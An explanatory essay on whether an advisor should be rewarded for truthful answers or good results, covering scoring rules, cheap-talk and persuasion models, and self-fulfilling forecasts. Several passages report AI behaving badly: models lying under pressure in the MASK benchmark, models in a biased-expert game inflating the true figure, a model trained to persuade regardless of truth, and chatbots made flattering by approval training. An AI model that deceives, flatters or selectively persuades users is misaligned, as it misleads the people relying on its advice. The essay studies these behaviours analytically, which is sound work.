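# Should an advisor care about the consequences of its advice being followed?

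## Judging advice by its truth or by its results

People take advice from doctors, weather forecasters, economists and, increasingly, AI systems. An advisor is a party that answers a question, and the asker is the party that asked it and may act on the answer. Anyone who pays, grades or trains an advisor has to choose whether to reward answers that are true or answers that turn out well when the asker follows them. These are often the same answers, but when they differ, the choice of reward matters a great deal.

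Suppose a forecaster tells a commuter there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and the commuter carries an umbrella all day but no rain falls. Judging the advice by its truth means checking the forecaster's record. If rain fell on about three in ten of the days that got a 30% forecast, the forecaster is doing the job properly, and one dry day counts for almost nothing. Judging the advice by its results means asking whether, over a season of following these forecasts, the commuter got soaked less and carried an umbrella less than they would have otherwise.

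A truth objective is a reward that depends only on how well the answer matches the facts. An outcome objective is a reward that depends on how good the world is after the asker acts on the answer. The second definition doesn't specify whose standards determine what is good, and this causes a fair number of problems.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, drew a similar distinction in meteorology between a forecast's quality (its match with the weather that followed) and its value (the benefit to people who used it). He added consistency, the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that only consistency is wholly in the forecaster's control. Outsiders can hardly check it, however. Murphy also wrote that "forecasts possess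 no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions, a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014) take as their motto in *Decisions, decisions…!*. Rewarding truth often leads to good decisions too, and it is usually easier to administer than rewarding results, so Murphy's point is not a conclusive argument for rewarding results alone.

### Four things "caring" can mean

The question "Should the forecaster care whether the commuter gets wet?" is ambiguous because "care" could mean several things. An advisor might predict the effects of its answer, receive a reward that depends on those effects, choose its answer because of them, or tell the asker about them when the asker wants to know.

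A forecaster in a coastal town believes that an offshore storm has a 60% chance of hitting. She knows that publishing this figure will send half the town inland and jam the only road out, which is a prediction of the same kind as her forecast of the storm's path. If the mayor asks what will happen when the figure is published, and she answers that the road will jam, she is reporting the effects of her forecast. Neither predicting the jam nor reporting it gives her a reason to publish a figure other than 60%. If she were paid a bonus for an orderly evening, her reward would depend on the effects, and if she lowered the figure to 40% to keep the road clear, she would be choosing her answer because of them. The bonus and the lowered figure often occur together, but a scrupulous forecaster may ignore the bonus, and one on a flat salary may lower the figure out of kindness or to protect her brother's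 seafront hotel.

An advisor can predict and report the effects of its advice without being rewarded for those effects or choosing its advice to bring them about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system designed around this separation. The predictor is meant to forecast the effects of its own released answers just as it forecasts anything else, and its training is meant to give it no stake in which effects occur. Whether training can achieve this is a separate question, but the distinction between predicting effects and aiming for them holds either way.

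### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. They call it undeluded if all its beliefs are true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A forecaster misled by a broken barometer who sincerely reports falling pressure is honest but not truthful.

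Evans and colleagues want standards for AI to aim at truthfulness, partly because one can check a statement against the world without first settling what, if anything, a machine believes. They also worry about "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe a falsehood because its developer rewards stating it and punishes only insincerity. They reject a standard that penalises only damaging falsehoods, because someone would have to trace the damage through a long run of later events and would miss victims who never realised they had been deceived. These are good practical reasons for the truth objective, but a system that says nothing is perfectly truthful, and the narrow standard they propose as a start also allows true statements chosen to mislead.

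Experiments on language models also show that a test of knowledge can't replace a test of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about the same facts both neutrally, to find out what they believed, and in scenarios that gave them a reason to say something false. They counted a statement that contradicted the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scenarios put pressure on them to lie, so the figures don't show how often current systems lie in ordinary use.

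### Paying a forecaster to say what she believes

Nobody can see inside a forecaster's head, so whether a reward for truth secures honesty depends on the formula. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" by putting down what the scoring method favoured instead of what they expected. Brier proposed a penalty calculated by taking the gap between the forecast probability of each possible result and what happened (1 if that result occurred, 0 if it didn't), squaring each gap, and adding up the squares. A forecaster who announces a probability r of rain then receives a penalty of 2(1 − r)² if it rains and 2r² if it stays dry. The penalty ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

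Say she really believes the chance is 30%. Her expected penalty is

0.3 × 2(1 − r)² + 0.7 × 2r².

A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain has an expected penalty of 0.42 if she announces 0.3, 0.44 if she announces 0.2, 0.50 if she announces 0.5, and 0.60 if she says "no rain". For any forecast r, the expected penalty is 0.42 + 2(r − 0.3)², so every departure from her real belief raises it, and larger departures raise it more. Other plausible formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and result, its expected value would be 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is smallest at r = 0, so she would do best to rule out rain even though she believes it has a 30% chance.

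A formula for scoring forecasts is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually holds, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out this standard definition. Brier's rule, also known as the quadratic score, is strictly proper. It calculates a weather forecaster's score from only her report and the actual weather. But her beliefs are her best guide to the weather, so she expects to score best by reporting them.

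All this assumes that the report cannot affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) drops this assumption and shows that honest reports then do not, in general, get the highest expected score. It describes the forecast's influence with a function f, which we can call a reaction function. If the announced forecast is p, then f(p) is the real probability of the event after the announcement. For rain, f is constant, because forecasts don't affect the weather. For a traffic jam, it might be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, because more drivers stay at home when a jam sounds more likely.

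A self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, is one that is still correct after the forecaster announces it. If f(p) is the real chance of the event after the forecaster announces p, then a self-consistent forecast satisfies f(p) = p. In the traffic example, the self-consistent forecast is 50%, while announcing 80% would lower the real chance to 32%. At least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever f is continuous.

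### When the truth also gives the best results

Suppose the commuter rates the annoyance of carrying the umbrella at 1 and of a soaking at 5. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected annoyance of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. That is more than 1, so the commuter should carry it. Palmer and Richardson give the general rule that a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the bad outcome exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. Here that threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

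Suppose the commuter knows only that it rains on 30% of days. A perfect forecaster would let her carry the umbrella only on wet days, which would lower her average cost from 1 to 0.3. A less skilled forecaster might sort the days into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of rain and the other with 50%. She would leave the umbrella at home on the 10% days, at an expected cost of 0.5, and carry it on the 50% days, at a cost of 1, for an average of 0.75. If the groups had chances of 25% and 35%, she would carry the umbrella every day, as she would without a forecast, so the forecasts would neither help nor hurt her.

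That information of this kind never hurts is a theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and finds forerunners, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good considers a person who can make a free observation before choosing among several acts. Write g(j, k) for what act j contributes to her expected utility in the cases where the observation has result k. Without the observation she must settle on one act for all the cases, and gets the largest total. With it she can pick the best act for each result separately and add up the winners:

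Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the observation shows, as with the 25% and 35% groups.

Good's theorem holds for an ideal chooser of the standard kind, such as the commuter with her single probability of 30%. *Can free evidence be bad?* considers people whose probabilities are imprecise, meaning ranges instead of single numbers. For them, the theorem fails on the plausible existing accounts of how they should decide.

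When an advisor's answer replaces the observation, the theorem gives conditions under which the two objectives agree: the answer affects results only through the asker's choice, the asker chooses well given what she learns, and the advisor and asker want the same thing. Under these conditions, an advisor seeking the best expected result can do no better than to truthfully tell the asker everything relevant. A proper scoring rule also encourages this, since it rewards informative forecasts as well as honest ones. The forecaster who says 30% every day averages a Brier penalty of 0.42, while one who can distinguish 10% days from 50% days averages 0.34.

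The truth objective may still seem stricter than necessary. The commuter only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above or below 20%. A forecast of 60% when the chance is 30% does her no harm, yet it raises the forecaster's expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.60. In a similar case from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), a forecaster says 40% when it rains 20% of the time and 60% when it rains 80% of the time. These errors do no harm to anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above.

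But forecasters rarely serve one person with a known threshold. Imagine a large public whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each member faces a loss of 1 and can take a precaution that costs as much as his or her threshold. If the real chance is q and the forecast is r, everyone with a threshold between the two numbers makes the wrong choice, and the extra cost, averaged over the public, is (r − q)²/2. Brier's extra penalty for the same error is 2(r − q)², always four times as much. *Learning Against Nature (2026)* cites Schervish's 1989 result that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to the expected payoff from a collection of yes-or-no decisions, where the decision maker does not know in advance which one she will face. The choice of rule determines how much weight each threshold gets. A proper score therefore already measures results, averaged over askers whose decisions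 the forecaster doesn't know.

### Three ways the agreement fails

Good's theorem concerns a single person who looks, learns and then chooses. When one person advises and another chooses, they may have different aims. For example, a forecaster might own a share in a stall that rents out umbrellas. On a day with a 10% chance of rain, a commuter does best without an umbrella, but the forecaster has a financial reason to say the chance is 40%. She may not even need to lie if she can mention the dark cloud and leave out the wind that is carrying it out to sea. Rewarding her for the outcomes of her advice doesn't solve this problem if the outcomes rewarded are the stall's takings.

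The asker may also make a bad choice after hearing the truth. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good's proof assumes a person who will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then pick the best act. His counterexample is a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act. A milder and more common case is a commuter who hears any figure under 50% as "it won't rain". If told 30%, she leaves the umbrella at home, at an expected loss of 1.5 instead of 1. An advisor rewarded for her comfort would say 60%, and she would be better off. This is the most sympathetic case for shading the truth, but the benefit may not last. Hu and Wu observe that someone who sees enough forecasts and enough weather will work out what each number really means and stop taking it at face value. A forecaster who has been saying 60% when the chance is 30% then has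 no plain way to announce a real 60%.

Finally, the answer may change the event it describes. Skyrms notes that Good's proof excludes this case too, and gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a school experiment from the 1960s in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to bloom intellectually. Eight months later those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, though the paper also cites a later review that warns against overstating such effects. A truth objective would have rewarded the prediction even though it had no basis when the teachers heard it, and its success gave nobody a reason to look for the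 mistake. Such an objective would also give a shrewd advisor a motive to pick the answer most likely to make itself come true.

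## The expert who wants a particular decision

A forecaster with a share in an umbrella stall wants the commuter to rent an umbrella whatever the weather. Most experts with interests of their own have aims closer to the asker's. A fire chief who advises a town council on new equipment agrees with the council that a badly equipped service needs more money than a well equipped one, but he wants the council to spend a little more than it would choose to. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that even a slight difference in aims like this can stop an expert from communicating an exact figure.

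### Why exact figures fail and vague ones survive

Suppose the council has up to £1 million to spend. Write ω for the right sum in millions of pounds, meaning the sum the council would choose if it knew everything the chief knows. The chief knows ω. The council knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chief sends a message, the council picks a sum a, and the losses are

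council: (a − ω)²

chief: (a − ω − b)².

The council does best when a equals ω, and the chief does best when a equals ω + b. In this example, b is 0.05, so he always wants £50,000 more than the right sum, and the council knows this. He can send any message without penalty and the council can't check it, so economists call this cheap talk.

If the council believed any figure he gave, he would report £350,000 whenever the right sum was £300,000 and get what he wanted. The council can predict this, so it would start deducting £50,000 from his figures. He would then add £100,000, and the council would have to deduct £100,000. Whatever amount the council settles on deducting, he gains by adding £50,000 more than that.

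A vaguer message can stay credible because it leaves the chief no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose he can say only that the right sum is low (under £133,000), middling (£133,000 to £467,000) or high (above £467,000). The council does best to spend the midpoint of the range he reports, which is about £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000. If the right sum is £400,000, the chief would like £450,000. Saying "middling" gets him £150,000 less than he wants, and saying "high" gets him £283,000 more, so he truthfully says "middling".

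This works only if the boundaries fall in the right places. When the right sum sits exactly on a boundary t, the chief must find the decisions on either side equally good, or he would misreport sums close to it. His preferred sum, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two decisions. If the range below t has length ℓ and the range above has length L, the decisions are t − ℓ/2 and t + L/2, and halfway between them is t + (L − ℓ)/4. So

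L = ℓ + 4b.

Each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, or £200,000 in this case. A lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an intuitive reason. If the ranges were equally long, a chief at the boundary between two of them would always claim the higher one. The higher range therefore has to be wide enough that claiming it risks getting him more than even he wants.

With N ranges, the shortest of length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

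2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so there can be at most three. The shortest range is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the others are 0.333 and 0.533 long. The boundaries are therefore near 0.13 and 0.47, the ones used above.

The chief and council might also settle on fewer ranges. There is always an equilibrium (a pair of habits that neither side gains by changing alone) in which he babbles and the council ignores him. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that before the chief learns the right sum, both sides expect to do best with the most ranges possible. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

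### A small difference in aims is expensive

Inside a range of length ℓ, the council's average squared error is ℓ²/12. Averaged over the three ranges, this comes to 0.0159, which corresponds to a typical error (the root mean square) of £126,000. That's two and a half times the £50,000 the two sides disagree about. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tabulate the losses for several other values of b. Converted into the council's money, they look like this, with the chief's own case and the case of no communication added:

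| Extra sum the chief wants | Most ranges he can convey | Council's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 |
| £40,000 | 4 | £115,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 |
| £80,000 | 3 | £162,000 |
| £120,000 | 2 | £188,000 |
| £250,000 or more | 1 | £289,000 |

The smallest disagreement does the most damage relative to its size. A £10,000 difference in aims leads to errors almost six times as large. Once the chief wants £250,000 more than the council does, the council learns nothing by asking him.

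The chief is also worse off, because his expected loss is always the council's loss plus b², or 0.0184 here. If the council could rely on him for the exact figure, his loss would be only b², or 0.0025. So before he learns the right sum, he would sign a binding promise to report it exactly, if anyone could enforce one. Both parties would prefer an advisor whom the council knew to be rewarded only for accuracy. This is a strong argument for the truth objective because it doesn't depend on taking the council's side.

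Failing that, the council could stop asking for advice and let the chief decide. He would overspend by £50,000 every time, much less than £126,000. But this comparison assumes he already knows what he needs to. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn about his own ideal decision and about the asker's. If he gets to decide, he investigates only his own ideal decision. If he has to persuade someone who discounts self-serving advice, he may have a reason to gather information that is equally useful to both, and in those cases asking for advice is better than handing over the decision. The council could also ask more people. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that an asker does well to consult experts with small biases in opposite directions, perhaps the fire chief and the town treasurer. Even then, the asker doesn't learn the exact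 figure if the arrangement has to keep working when the experts' own information might contain some error.

### Telling the truth selectively

The fire chief was free to say anything. An auditor or an expert witness may face ruin for a false statement but still be free to leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two matching kinds of model: cheap talk, in which people can say anything, and the models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold information but not lie.

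Withholding does the chief little good if the council knows that he has documents proving the right sum. A chief with proof of £900,000 will show it. The council can then infer that a chief who shows nothing has proof of a lower sum, so a chief with proof of £800,000 will show his too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower sum. This reasoning fails when the asker doesn't know what evidence the expert has. The umbrella forecaster could mention the dark cloud and leave out the wind because the commuter didn't know she had measured it.

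An expert can also avoid having anything to hide by choosing what she looks into. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the expert has to acquire her information, usually at a cost, before she speaks. She never looks into what she would only withhold, so she tells the asker everything she knows, but the asker may still be badly informed.

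*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far an expert can influence a decision without concealing anything. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. She and the prosecutor both know at the outset that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full results. The judge knows what he chose and why.

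Suppose a judge faces 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, and convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect one. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. To the judge, each of these 60 people has a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent.

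No investigation can do better for him. The judge's belief in guilt has to average 30% across all defendants, since evidence that raises her suspicion of some must lower it for others. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50%. If she convicts a share c of defendants, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 60%.

The judge makes no error of reasoning, and her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had heard nothing and acquitted everyone. Good's theorem, that free information can't hurt an ideal chooser, holds here, but the prosecutor has arranged things so that the information doesn't help the judge either.

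The prosecutor's statements are all true, but he chose what to investigate, and so which truths he could report, in order to win convictions. A rule against false statements is therefore not a truth objective when an interested party selects the statements. It would be better to score him on the probabilities he gives the judge. Suppose he has to state a probability of guilt for each defendant and is scored with Brier's penalty. The investigation he prefers would have him say 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for 40, for an average penalty of 0.30. A perfect investigation would reduce the penalty to zero. If he cared more about the penalty than about convictions, he would investigate properly, so the reward for truth has to influence what he chooses to find out.

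The example makes two strong assumptions: the prosecutor picks the investigation before he knows its result, and he can't hide the result afterwards. Some real advisors come close to meeting these conditions. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses which initial animal tests to run. If the company could also hide bad results, a regulator would have reason to trust the good ones less.

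Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer aims can lead to less information, contrary to what the fire chief's case would suggest and to Crawford and Sobel's model, where they lead to more. Suppose the judge's preferences move closer to the prosecutor's, and she becomes willing to convict at a 40% probability of guilt. He can then run a less accurate investigation that incriminates 75 people, 45 of them innocent. If she will convict at 30%, he needn't investigate at all.

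The judge might have a defence if she could bind herself to convict only on conclusive proof. By the same arithmetic, the prosecutor would then run a perfect investigation, because it would win him 30 convictions and anything less would win him fewer. *Information Bargaining* (2025) similarly argues that part of the persuader's advantage comes from making the first proposal, not just from having private information. It tests the idea with language models in 87 settings, 62 of which have clear theoretical answers. Only two of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched those answers well enough to be used, and their behaviour in long-term persuasion resembled their behaviour in long-term bargaining. Since the test kept only models that agreed with theory, it's weak evidence about how people would act.

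### What an interested expert is good for

This argument does not count against an expert who wants exactly what the asker wants. If b is zero, the fire chief has no reason to distort his figure and the council has no reason to doubt it, so he can report the exact figure and no information is lost.

Such a chief will also volunteer useful information that an objective based only on truth doesn't reward. Suppose the council asks how many fire engines are in working order. "Six" is true and answers the question, but a chief who wants the council to spend its money well will add that two of the six are going to fail their inspection in March. A chief rewarded only for true answers gets nothing extra for mentioning this, and would do equally well by stating irrelevant facts. Brier's penalty doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know which forecasts to ask for. An expert who cares about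 the decision can work out what the asker needs to know, including things the asker would never have thought to ask.

A somewhat biased expert may be better than an impartial one who knows less. With advice from the chief who wants an extra £50,000, the council is typically £126,000 out. It would do worse with an honest accountant who has no stake in the fire service but whose estimates are typically £200,000 out.

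The model assumes the council knows how large b is, but this can be difficult to find out. A council that wrongly took b to be zero would accept the chief's inflated figure and overspend every time. The council can try to reduce b by hiring a chief who shares its outlook, or by paying him a share of whatever it gains. But outsiders can't always see such interests, whether the advisor is a salesman on commission or a chatbot that training on user approval has made prone to flattery.

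### Language models in the expert's position

Experiments have found that people playing games like the fire chief's reveal more information than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites several experiments in which people do this even when they play only once. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the chief's position. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, the value of b and both sides' payoffs, and then wrote one short message. The main runs covered 200 states at five values of b. In some runs the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, in others it stressed honesty, and in the rest it did neither. With later additions, the study collected 39,569 responses.

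The models mostly sent the true state plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the figures were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal the state to the nearest twentieth), the models averaged 0.82 at b = 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium allows 0.18. This average leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses.

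A message of "0.42" when the state is 0.30 is not an accurate report. It might be a recommendation, since the neutral prompt didn't specify what a number in the message should mean. The simulated receiver had also learned from each model's other messages how to undo the added amount, so the exaggeration gained the model nothing. But a user who took 0.42 to be the state would do exactly what the model's payoff favoured.

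The researchers also checked whether the models could play the equilibrium when given a hint. They told each model how many ranges the theory allows and counted how often it named a correct one. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on b, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the hint gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode it with any regularity, naming a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. In the earlier test, the others may have worked out the answer, or they may have fitted a remembered formula to the number in the hint.

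The first analysis of these results was badly wrong because it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. It showed GPT-5.5 conveying only two ranges, when the model was giving all seven correct ranges to six decimal places. The researchers caught the error by rereading the messages. They also note the experiment's main limit, which is that vagueness didn't help the models against a receiver that had already learned to decode them. Following the hint raised a model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. So we can't infer from the models' openness what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

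Other work gives language models the prosecutor's role. A chatbot can't easily commit to a disclosure policy, so researchers have tried putting the policy into words. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses language models to solve the persuasion game in ordinary language and writes the persuader's policy into the listener's prompt. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader announces its policy during the conversation. But this announcement is cheap talk unless something outside the conversation holds the persuader to the policy.

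In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested how well models persuade and then trained one to do it better. In 475 cases drawn from four collections of debates and opinions, one model argued for a claim and a small listener model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave its opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader, moved the listener an average of 0.23 points towards the claim with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it 1.04 points and GPT-4o moved it 0.62.

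The training used a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and rewarded it according to how far the listener moved. The reward did not depend on whether the claim was true or the arguments were accurate, so the model was trained purely to achieve the persuader's goal. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model had learned more than the quirks of a single listener, because its gain also rose with two listeners that were not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one and from 0.80 to 0.87 with the other.

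These listeners were all small language models, and some were much easier to persuade than others. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one of them by 1.48 points and another by 0.23. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and their ratings suggested that the listeners' opinions changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But the reviewers rated only the listeners' changes of opinion, so the study doesn't show how far the same arguments would have moved the reviewers themselves. Cheng and You also classified the persuaders' tactics and found that the most common were evidence, credibility and appeals to impact, which an honest advisor would also use.

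## The election forecast that changes votes

The fire chief and the prosecutor gave poor advice because each wanted a particular decision. A pollster who wants only to be accurate can have problems too, because people read election forecasts before they vote. Some may stay home when the result looks certain, and others may rally to the candidate who is behind.

This worry is much older than computer models of elections. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes his reasoning that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity, which changes the outcome it was about. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society but not predictions about nature.

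*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave the problem its most famous name and example. In 1932, an imaginary bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and it fails when depositors rush to withdraw their money. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it does not come true.

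Someone whose prediction helps bring about the predicted outcome can cite that outcome as proof, as with the pupils whose teachers expected them to bloom. Merton gives the real example of white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Excluded from unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton argues that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because Black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions admitted them.

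### A forecast that stays true after publication

Two papers replied to the doubters in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. They wrote about prices, while Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where voters might move towards the candidate the forecast puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one it puts behind (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

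Let p be the vote share that the pollster publishes for candidate A, and let f(p) be the share A then gets. This is the reaction function from before, with a vote share in place of a probability. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because nobody gets more than 100%. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. On a graph, an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal.

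Suppose an accurate private poll gives A 52%, and for published figures near one half

f(p) = 0.52 − 1.5(p − 0.5).

This is a strong underdog effect, in which every extra point the pollster forecasts for A lowers A's vote by a point and a half. If he publishes 52%, A gets 49% and loses, but if he publishes 50.8%, A gets 50.8% and wins. A wins if the published figure is below about 51.3% and loses if it is higher.

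The pollster's choice of number therefore decides the election, but 50.8% is the only number that will be true once he announces it. The 52% figure is still a correct report of what people told him, and of what would happen if he kept quiet, but it is wrong as a forecast of the election that will take place. Someone has to specify which of these questions the pollster is answering before a truth objective can determine what he should publish. If the question is who will win, he has to publish a number that differs from his own poll, and anyone who has seen the poll may accuse him of tampering. A pollster who dislikes A could do more damage by publishing the raw figure, and he could correctly say that he had changed nothing.

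Even an honest pollster has to find the self-consistent forecast, and proving that one exists doesn't give him a way to find it. Suppose he could hold the same election repeatedly, each time publishing the previous result as his forecast. He would publish 52% and see 49%, publish 49% and see 53.5%, then publish 53.5% and see 46.75%, missing by more each time. If the underdog effect were a third as strong, the same method would approach the self-consistent forecast of about 51.3%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem of this kind for machine learning, under which repeatedly retraining a model on the data it has influenced converges if the influence is weak enough.

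Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can succeed without knowing the reaction function. In one version, she keeps a record of her forecasts and their results. In each round, she looks for a number near which her past forecasts have been neither too high nor too low overall. After many rounds, she makes each new forecast by picking one of her past forecasting rules at random. The average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to about one percentage point takes roughly ten thousand rounds. That is feasible for a school system that makes predictions about thousands of pupils, but not for a country that elects a president every four years.

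The randomness matters because some reaction functions have jumps. Perdomo mentions schools where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the pupil. As an example, he supposes that announcing p makes the real chance p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. No single forecast is then self-consistent. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly above 50% will be right on average, but the event is then as unpredictable as the coin toss. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, whereas announcing 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01. A forecaster paid for accuracy may therefore not want to give the self-consistent answer.

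Later economists also qualified the 1954 result. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases. Morgenstern was wrong to think that influence alone rules out a correct forecast, but his pessimism holds up better in practice, since a pollster needs to know how voters will react to figures he has never published.

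### Do forecasts change real votes?

The most detailed experiments are in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020). The researchers told 4,151 Americans about an invented Senate race, giving some a candidate's expected vote share and others the equivalent chance of winning. Those told the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. Those told the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

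To test whether forecasts change voting behaviour, researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for their team, which they were told would raise its chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw an expected vote share and a chance of winning, both picked at random. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4%, and moving it 40 points reduced voting by 6.9%. Changing the vote share had no detectable effect. For comparison, forecasts of the 2016 presidential election gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning.

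Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more voters than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the direction of the forecast mattered. In the survey, though, stating a chance of winning increased people's certainty most when their preferred candidate was ahead. In the worst case, 3.4% of the leader's supporters would stay at home after seeing a 70% forecast, and everyone else would vote. In the survey's conversion, a 70% chance corresponds to a little over 52% of the vote. The leader's share would fall to just over 51%, still enough to win. But a forecaster with very precise polls might give a 70% chance to a candidate on 50.8%, who would then fall to 49.9% and lose. So the reaction in the pollster example is stronger than this evidence suggests for an ordinary poll, but it isn't absurd for a very confident forecast of a very close race.

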